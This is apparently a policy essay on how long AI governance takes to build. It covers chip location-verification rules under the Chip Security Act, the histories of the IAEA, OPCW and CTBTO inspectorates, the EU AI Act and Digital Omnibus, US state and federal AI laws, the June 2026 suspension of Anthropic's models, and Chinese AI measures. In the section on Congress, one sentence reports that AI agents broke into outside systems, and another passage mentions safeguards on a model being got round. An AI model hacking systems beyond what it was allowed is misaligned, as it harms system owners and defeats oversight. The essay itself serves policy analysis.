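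The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Act then became part of negotiations over the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Megaspeed scandal gave new momentum to supporters of chip restrictions. On 3 December, the last senator whose agreement was needed approved adding the Act to the defence bill with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By the following day, Congress had neither released nor passed the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

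The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June. If the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 with the same deadlines, the timetable would be as follows.

| Step | Latest time allowed | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
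| Final rule and first requirement | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if the government wants one | 2 years after that assessment | December 2030 |

The first requirement would then take effect about two years and seven months after the bill's introduction, though the technology takes about one year to prepare. The original bill allowed only 180 days after enactment. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines, but notes that they are upper limits and that the Commerce Department could move faster.

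Even in December 2027, the Act might not put any checking equipment into chips, because Huizenga's text lets the department choose written assurances from reliable companies over location checks by signal delay, periodic on-site audits, or other methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects to the audits because operators who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The text also says it does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or a "kill switch" that could disable one. This suggests that location checking would use the update route.

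For a treaty, the bigger gap is that the Act doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. China would be unlikely to accept checks on its own chips while most American chips had none. The requirement also applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so owners of chips already installed in other countries could leave them as they are. But the Act would let the department keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

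### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

A feature in new chips does nothing about the chips that companies have already bought. Governments wouldn't have to wait for those to wear out, though, because the world's stock of computing power grows so fast that old chips soon make up a small share of it.

Let the total stock be C when every new chip starts to carry the feature, and let the total grow by a factor g each year. After t years the total is C × g<sup>t</sup>. If nobody scraps any old chips, the part without the feature is still C, so its share is

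C / (C × g<sup>t</sup>) = 1 / g<sup>t</sup>

With g at 2.5, the share after two years is 16 percent. Growth has recently been faster. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share after two years is 9 percent.

The formula holds only if every new chip carries the feature, which is unlikely if some countries make their own chips. If only a fraction f of newly added computing power carries it, the share of all computing power without it is (1 − f) + f / g<sup>t</sup>. That share never falls below 1 − f, however long governments wait.

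| Years since the feature's introduction | Share without it, g = 2.5 | Share without it, g = 3.3 | Share without it, g = 3.3, if a tenth of new capacity lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 13% |

After the first couple of years, getting the remaining manufacturers to take part matters more than waiting for old chips to become rare. A treaty that included Nvidia but not China's chip makers would leave a permanent gap, which would probably grow if China produced more of its own chips.

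On these assumptions, a feature that governments specified in January 2027 would first reach working chips around the start of 2030 and be in about 90 percent of computing capacity two years later. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for making data-centre rules verifiable, which implies a date close to this, the end of 2031. But the calculation depends on engineers already knowing what to specify, and they don't know this for most kinds of checking other than location.

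A small share of the total can still be a lot of computing power. After two years of growth at the recent rate, today's 20 million leading chips would be only 9 percent of the total, but they would still be enough for forty clusters of 500,000 chips. Each cluster would be about the size needed for a training run well beyond today's leading models. The chips whose owners nobody has traced might be enough for one or several such clusters.

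Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the same 20 million chips could do the work of 160 million within two years. This makes old chips more of a threat if governments want the treaty to prevent any model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. If they want it to keep a rival from getting ahead, the old chips matter less each year, because everyone else's capacity grows as well.

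Governments with the second worry would have to deal with old chips by registering them, fitting devices to them, moving them to monitored sites or buying them up. Scher and Thiergart list gathering and tracking existing chips among the tasks that must start early. Starting early matters because each year's delay multiplies the stock of unequipped chips by g. At recent growth rates, putting the feature into new chips one year later would leave the equivalent of about 66 million of today's chips without it, instead of 20 million.

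## How long does it take to build an inspectorate?

Monitoring equipment produces evidence, but an inspectorate has to interpret it, visit sites where something looks wrong, and report to governments that distrust one another. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention made their first visits more than four years after preparations began. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was forty years old before it got the powers it now uses to look for hidden nuclear work. The network for detecting nuclear tests was 91 percent complete at the end of 2025, almost 29 years after work on it began.

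### What inspectors need

Inspectors need a legal right of access that specifies where they may go, how much notice they must give and what they may look at. They also need baseline declarations, in which each government lists what it has, so that they can compare each site with what was declared. For a treaty on training runs, the declarations would cover data centres, chips and what the chips are used for.

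Inspectors need technical training and practice in dealing with reluctant hosts. They and the host both have to approve the equipment, since the host may suspect that the inspectors' instruments collect too much, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged its own. Inspectors also have to keep what they learn secret, or companies and armies will stop cooperating. Member governments have to pay for all this, usually through annual contributions.

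An inspectorate also needs a procedure for disputes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at the IAEA. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but it reports its findings to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

### Nuclear inspections and Iraq

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and keep it separate from weapons. Its first inspection rules came in 1961 and covered only small reactors. Its inspectors first visited one in 1962, in Norway. During the 1960s, inspectors could check only the facilities and materials that governments had agreed to place under inspection, often because a foreign supplier insisted.

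The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave IAEA inspectors much more to inspect. From March 1970 it obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. A committee of member states wrote a model inspection agreement in less than a year, but each country then had to conclude its own with the IAEA. Finland's took effect in February 1972, but the one covering West Germany and other Euratom members took effect only in February 1977, and Japan's followed that December. Much of that delay occurred because these countries were slow to ratify the treaty itself.

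Iraq's agreement dated from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with far wider powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The 1972 agreement had confined routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities, so inspectors could confirm that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete.

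Giving inspectors better powers took six years. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 and called it "93+2" because it was supposed to last two years. It lasted four because governments had to negotiate the new legal rights that some of the measures needed. In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities, admit inspectors to more places at short notice, and let them take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

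Each state decides separately whether to accept the protocol. Iran had not accepted it by 2002, when, as Wasil and colleagues recount, an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme. An AI treaty that let inspectors enter only declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited, and correcting it later could take years. Negotiators would do better to include access to suspected sites in the original text, even if that made agreement harder.

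### Four years of preparation for chemical weapons inspections

A preparatory commission is a temporary organisation in which the states that have signed a treaty get ready for its entry into force. The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention created one in January 1993, as soon as the convention opened for signature. It had 162 member states by the end and took every decision by consensus, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997). (The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the permanent body that replaced it.)

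The commission's committees wrote inspection guidelines, safety rules and a confidentiality policy. They agreed on specifications for the inspectors' equipment, and the staff bought about 15,000 items. Delegates formally approved changes as small as adding three decontamination kits at 1,500 dollars each.

The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but not before January 1995. The commission didn't want to pay hundreds of people to wait, so it kept a core staff of 123 and planned to expand to 229 after the 65th ratification. This came on 31 October 1996, more than two years after the earliest date the commission had planned for. In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors began a 20-week course, which included trial inspections in seven countries, and 135 finished. The OPCW hired 111 of them when the convention entered into force on 29 April. The other 24 came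 from countries that had not ratified by then, and 14 of those joined later in the year.

The commission's budgets totaled 115.5 million guilders, plus 30.4 million for the final expansion. The OPCW's budget for 1997 was another 88.8 million guilders, which the Arms Control Association put at nearly 45 million dollars. At that exchange rate, the preparations cost roughly 74 million dollars.

Inspections began in June 1997, about a month after entry into force. The OPCW could start this quickly because the commission had already recruited staff. By the end of the year, inspectors had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). They visited every declared chemical weapons production facility within the deadline.

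But a preparatory commission could not supply the baseline. Only 31 of the 87 governments that owed declarations in the first month sent them on time, and many of the declarations were incomplete. The planners had also overestimated how much there was to inspect. They had assumed 950 plants handling chemicals in the convention's second-highest risk category, and governments declared 265. For a broader group of chemical plants, the estimate was 15,000 and governments declared 3,589. Some of the gap came from late declarations, and some from disagreement about how dilute a chemical had to be before a plant could ignore it.

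The OPCW's arrangements for protecting secrets also failed at first. It had installed an electronic system for the declarations, but experts from five countries audited it and found that its surroundings needed better security. Staff therefore had to photocopy the declarations and file them on paper, which took far more people than planned. Agreeing on a list of instruments in The Hague also didn't guarantee that inspectors could use them on site. Hosts restricted the use of approved equipment in 37 inspections.

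The OPCW also underspent its 1997 budget by 36 million guilders, with more than half of the underspend in the inspectorate. Governments paid their contributions late, and when the money came, the personnel and purchasing offices had too few staff to spend it.

It is hard to say how much of the four years was working time. The commission had planned for the possibility of having only two. That would probably have been too little time, since its laboratory did not open until September 1996 and delegates were still approving equipment specifications in the final months. The last stage, from the 65th ratification to the first inspections, took seven months, but only because so much of the work was already done.

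### Listening for nuclear tests

Preparation for the test-ban network began long before the treaty existed. In July 1976, governments in the Geneva disarmament talks set up a group of scientific experts to study how countries could work together to detect and identify earthquakes and underground explosions (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Negotiations on the treaty didn't start until 1994. By then the group had tested its methods twice, and in January 1995 it began a third, full-scale test, in which 60 countries took part (Conference on Disarmament, *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement*, 1996).

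The test included a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, where analysts processed the incoming signals. When the test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, began work in Vienna in March 1997, it could take over the prototype's software instead of writing its own. It had nine staff that month and 95 by the end of the year, according to CTBTO (2013), a history of its first fifteen years.

Progress on the stations was slower. The network is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. To be certified, a station must meet technical specifications and send a steady stream of data that nobody can secretly alter.

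| Date | Progress | Share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 50 of 321 stations complete or nearly up to specification, none certified | 16% |
| October 2006 | Network partly operating | About 60% |
| 2013 | Network mostly in place | About 90% |
| End of 2019 | 300 of 337 stations and laboratories certified | 89% |
| End of 2025 | 307 of 337 stations and laboratories certified | 91% |

The 2006 and 2013 figures are the CTBTO's own estimates of how much was ready, so they are not strictly comparable with the counts of certified facilities. The 2019 count comes from *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, and the latest from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

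The original plan was to finish the monitoring stations in three years, which the CTBTO now calls unrealistic. Many of the station locations listed in the treaty were wrong, and governments could not formally amend a treaty that had not entered into force. Staff needed permission to work in each host country, so they began with temporary exchanges of letters. At the end of 2025, only 42 of the 89 host countries had a full agreement in force. Some of the remaining stations are meant for countries that have never signed the treaty.

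The experts' early work seems to have helped most where they had done the most testing. At the end of 1999, 25 percent of the stations that detect ground vibrations were complete or nearly so, compared with 5 percent of all the others. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the experts' work, because many such stations already existed for studying earthquakes. Progress was slower on equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases, which can leak from an underground explosion, because the technology wasn't ready. During the treaty negotiations, only one automatic system was close to completion. The CTBTO began testing systems in 1999 and certified the first in 2010. By the end of 2025, it had certified 26 of the 40 it needs.

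An unfinished monitoring network can still be useful. The CTBTO's network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when it was about 60 percent ready, even though the treaty was not in force and still isn't. On-site inspections have lagged behind because nobody can demand one until the treaty is in force. The CTBTO chose Namibia to host a large practice inspection in 2026, the first since 2014. The organisation also has to replace ageing equipment in the network before it has finished building it. Around 2006, limits on how long staff may stay forced it to replace almost all its professional staff. It had 340 employees from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO (2025)).

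### How AI inspections would differ

Large data centres are in some ways easier to inspect than chemical plants, because there are fewer of them and their owners can't easily hide or move them. But inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by counting them. Within minutes, a company could switch its chips from answering customers' questions to training a model without changing anything a visitor would notice, so inspectors would learn little from one visit about what the chips do the next day.

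One solution is to keep inspectors on site permanently, as at some of the American plants that destroy chemical weapons. This requires many inspectors. In 1997, monitoring those plants took 61 percent of all the days OPCW inspectors worked. The START nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also allowed permanent monitoring at certain sites. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges instead, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust explain the change.

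The difference in staffing is easy to estimate. The OPCW's guideline was that an inspector should spend about 120 days a year on site. If a treaty covered 100 data centres and kept four inspectors at each one every day of the year, it would need

100 × 4 × 365 / 120 ≈ 1,200 inspectors.

If trusted equipment did the continuous monitoring and four inspectors visited each site for three days a month, it would need

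100 × 4 × 36 / 120 = 120 inspectors.

The OPCW started with about that many. Training 1,200 people in courses of the same size and length, one after another, would take about three and a half years. An inspectorate could run several courses at once if it found enough teachers, but how big it has to be still depends on the verification technology.

Equipment approval would have to work differently too. OPCW delegates could spend years on the specifications of a sampling kit because chemistry changes slowly. Inspection software for AI would need regular updates as people found ways to deceive it, and 162 governments could not approve each update by consensus. A small technical body could approve them, if the main powers trusted its members.

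The secrets would also be more valuable. A company may lose one product if a chemical recipe is stolen, but a stolen model could give a rival years of work in a single file. The jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would reduce the risk of theft. The OPCW's trouble with its document system suggests that the security audit should come well before the first declarations.

A smaller inspectorate could check national regulators instead of companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization works this way, as a chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) explains. It audits how countries supervise aviation safety and publishes the results, but leaves airlines and airports to national authorities. Countries can add penalties of their own. After the United States judged Mexico's supervision inadequate in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the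 United States for more than two years. Auditing regulators could work for AI among countries that trust one another's regulators. It would be much less effective between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other's government of helping its companies cheat.

### Who could do the inspecting?

Government bodies that test AI models are the most obvious source of staff. Britain announced a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute published its first test results in May 2024, thirteen months after the taskforce was announced. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023 and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model that they had tested before its release. The British institute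 is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

They became useful in about a year, much faster than any of the three international organisations. They could recruit under one country's rules and did not need other governments to agree on their equipment. Companies also let them in voluntarily, which spared them the slowest step, but a company can refuse. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate models, though it cannot send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. China's counterpart, launched in 2025, is a network of existing institutions.

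Staff at the national AI safety institutes know how to find out what a model can do, which would help in judging whether it had passed an agreed safety test. Most of them have not been trained to establish which chips produced the model, or whether a data centre's operator has hidden some of its work. That takes chip engineers, security specialists and people who know how data centres run, few of whom work on AI verification yet. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, but an inspectorate that hired most of them would leave Britain with few testers of its own.

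Nationality would also limit recruitment. The preparatory commissions for the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties hired only citizens of countries that had signed them. An AI inspectorate would need both Americans and Chinese, and each government would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. Joint training could begin before there is a treaty, with practice inspections of data centres that contain nothing secret. In 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War started working together on test-ban monitoring, twenty years before the treaty opened for signature.

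## How long do national and European AI laws take?

Inspectors can enter a company's data centre only if national law allows it, and a treaty on training runs would bind developers only through national laws. The European Union took 39 months to bring its AI Act into force, and the Act's last duties will apply four years after that. California took just under two years, including a failed first attempt, to bring a law on the most capable models into effect. But in June 2026 the American government took two of the world's most capable models out of use in one evening, without passing a law.

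### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit checks and medical devices. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and had few European users at the time.

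National governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though they had been discussing the idea for about a year. The European Parliament added stricter rules in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves, and negotiators reached a deal only in December, after talks over three days. Lawyers and translators then prepared the text in 24 languages, Parliament and the governments voted on it, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

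Entry into force has less immediate effect in EU law than in a treaty. It often only starts a transition period, and companies' duties begin later, on "application dates", according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Regulators may get their powers later still. The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025, but national authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. The rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

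| Duty | Companies must comply from | Time from proposal | Regulators can enforce from | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
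| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Nobody had proposed the rules for general-purpose models by April 2021, so it is fairer to count from December 2022. From then, they took two years and eight months to apply and three years and eight months to become enforceable. These figures are the most relevant to a treaty on training runs, since this part of the Act contains the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and must then assess and reduce the most serious risks. EU law therefore already contains part of the imagined rule, although it does not make the developer wait for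 an answer.

A high-risk system that is on the market before its date in the table is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes clear that this exemption also covers later units of the same model. A company could therefore keep selling its 2027 hiring software for years without meeting the new requirements.

### The Digital Omnibus

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk dates. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, one of a group of bills to simplify the EU's digital rules. It delayed the duties for hiring, credit and similar uses by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products by twelve months, from August 2027 to August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards, which set out how companies can comply, and to member states that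 were slow to set up their authorities.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and the agreed text on 16 June, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. EU governments approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

The process took eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act needed. The Omnibus was a much smaller law, but legislators also had a strong reason to finish on time. Without an agreement by the deadline, companies would have had to meet requirements before the standards for them were finished.

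Legislators also used the Omnibus to tighten the AI Act. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, only about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

### Did the EU legislate too early?

Critics of the Act can point out that its first draft missed the most important technology and that it had to be amended before its main chapter applied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She considers the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real, and thinks Brussels has mostly given itself more time. The postponement was also unfair to companies that had prepared for August 2026, since competitors that had done nothing got another sixteen months.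 The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, but legislators have already moved fixed dates once, so companies may expect them to do it again.

The Commission replies that it has kept the rules and is only preparing the supporting documents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the delay "is not about backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. This doesn't answer Raposo's objection, because if the requirements are wrong, extra time to prepare for them won't help.

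Only part of the EU AI Act has been delayed. The rules on high-risk systems, which depend on standards bodies and on authorities in 27 countries, are late. The rules on general-purpose models applied on schedule, and they depend mostly on the Commission's AI Office. The EU was able to add them to a bill it was already negotiating when ChatGPT appeared. The Act also lets the Commission change the computing threshold in these rules without a new law.

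The AI Office exists because of the early start, and the Omnibus expanded its role. It now supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the Office's new powers to those of competition regulators. The Office can demand information, carry out inspections, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

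Starting later would probably not have helped the high-risk chapter, because a later law would have needed the same standards. The Commission formally asked for them only in 2023, two years after it proposed the law. The EU seems to have erred by setting the dates before it knew how long the standards would take. For the most capable models, the early start looks like an advantage. One law is not enough evidence to tell whether this holds for governance in general.

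### American states

In the United States, the states have moved faster than Congress. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training, and later to get an outside audit every year. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

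Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

| Law | Introduced | Outcome | In effect | Time from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | – |
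| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Due January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | Signed, May 2024 | Replaced before it applied | – |

California took one year and eleven months, counting from SB 1047. The veto accounted for about eleven of those months and also changed what the law required. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have set requirements for them to meet before training. California has since started to restore some of what it lost in the veto. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

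New York's RAISE Act has similar aims to California's SB 53. The legislature took about three months to pass it, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. Lawyers and officials could have written those changes in a few weeks, which means much of the six months between passage and signing was waiting time.

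Colorado's AI law followed a similar course to the EU's over a shorter period. Passed in 2024, it required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the replacement removes many important safety and testing requirements. Unlike the EU's law, Colorado's original Act had no parts already in effect, so two years of effort produced no enforceable duties under it.

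State laws can reach the leading developers, several of which have their headquarters in California, but Congress can override those laws with a federal statute. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to an industry count in another Broadband Breakfast article, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies that object to differing state laws have asked Congress for a single national standard.

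### What Congress has and has not passed

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Three and a half years later, Congress has passed no general law on the safety of these models, only narrower laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law on energy project permits that requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). The Chip Security Act could pass within weeks as part of the defence bill, but it is about where exported chips go.

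Slow procedure alone does not explain how long laws take. The permitting bill became law in about three months because both parties and the president wanted it. Its sponsors introduced it in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November.

Congress and the White House have not agreed on what to do about state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a plan for a national standard and asked it to legislate by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

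The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

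Then the Democrats won both houses in November. Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The election may make a law more likely without making it quick. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

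Some of the delay has been useful. Obernolte and Trahan could copy ideas from laws that California and New York had already passed, and a future Congress will have evidence of how those laws worked. But the drafting is well advanced, and what remains is mostly a political choice about who gets to regulate. The remaining delay is therefore mainly waiting, which a scare could shorten, though the scares of 2026 have not done so yet. In September, after companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

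### What the president did in June 2026

The executive branch moved much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. It later released to the public Fable, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. The White House prepared an executive order in response, abruptly postponed the signing in late May, and issued a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

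The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the test's threshold and become "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

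Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and it argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

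The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, and it waited until July for the administration's approval to release the model widely. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

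### Why executive action is fast, and what it costs

A president can act quickly through powers that Congress has already granted. The Commerce Department has long controlled exports of sensitive technology, and it can treat giving a foreigner access to that technology as an export. Congress also exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and collect comments, and from much of court review. One official could therefore sign a letter that takes effect the same day.

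It also mattered that Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled or rented. If it had published the models for anyone to download, it could not have recalled them in response to any letter. Export controls also offer no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model in the United States, which the imagined treaty would sometimes require.

The speed has value because, if Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for Congress would have left it in use for months or years. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through an open, fair process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

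In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. He concedes that no single step amounts to one, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it, an authority Congress never explicitly gave him. The framework is voluntary only in a narrow legal sense. No law makes a developer ask permission, but after June, a developer that didn't ask would have had to wonder whether its own models might be next.

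Companies also cannot tell what the rules are, because the administration has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, lists what was still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so a ban on sharing would end some of the little international checking that exists.

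The US government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review of an AI model while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has for decades published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified.

Executive measures are also easy to reverse. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the government, which is close to the first half of the imagined rule. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. A statute can also change, as Colorado's did, but only if a majority of legislators votes to change it.

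The June order may still have saved a later Congress some work. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls it scaffolding for a mandatory system, because the government now has to build a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the hardest part is deciding which models are covered. If the agencies have solved that, Congress could put their answer into law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would then give the commerce secretary a firmer basis for the next directive.

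### China's quick measures and slow statute

China has regulated AI mostly through administrative measures. These are binding rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues with other ministries under existing cybersecurity and data laws. The national legislature does not vote on them.

| Subject | Public draft | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
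| Synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | Just under 1 year |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | Just under 1 year |

The Chinese times exclude any work officials did before publishing a draft, as do the European times, which start with the Commission's proposal. China's generative AI measures were ready within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Since 2023, providers of some AI services offered to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator before launch, which is a form of licensing.

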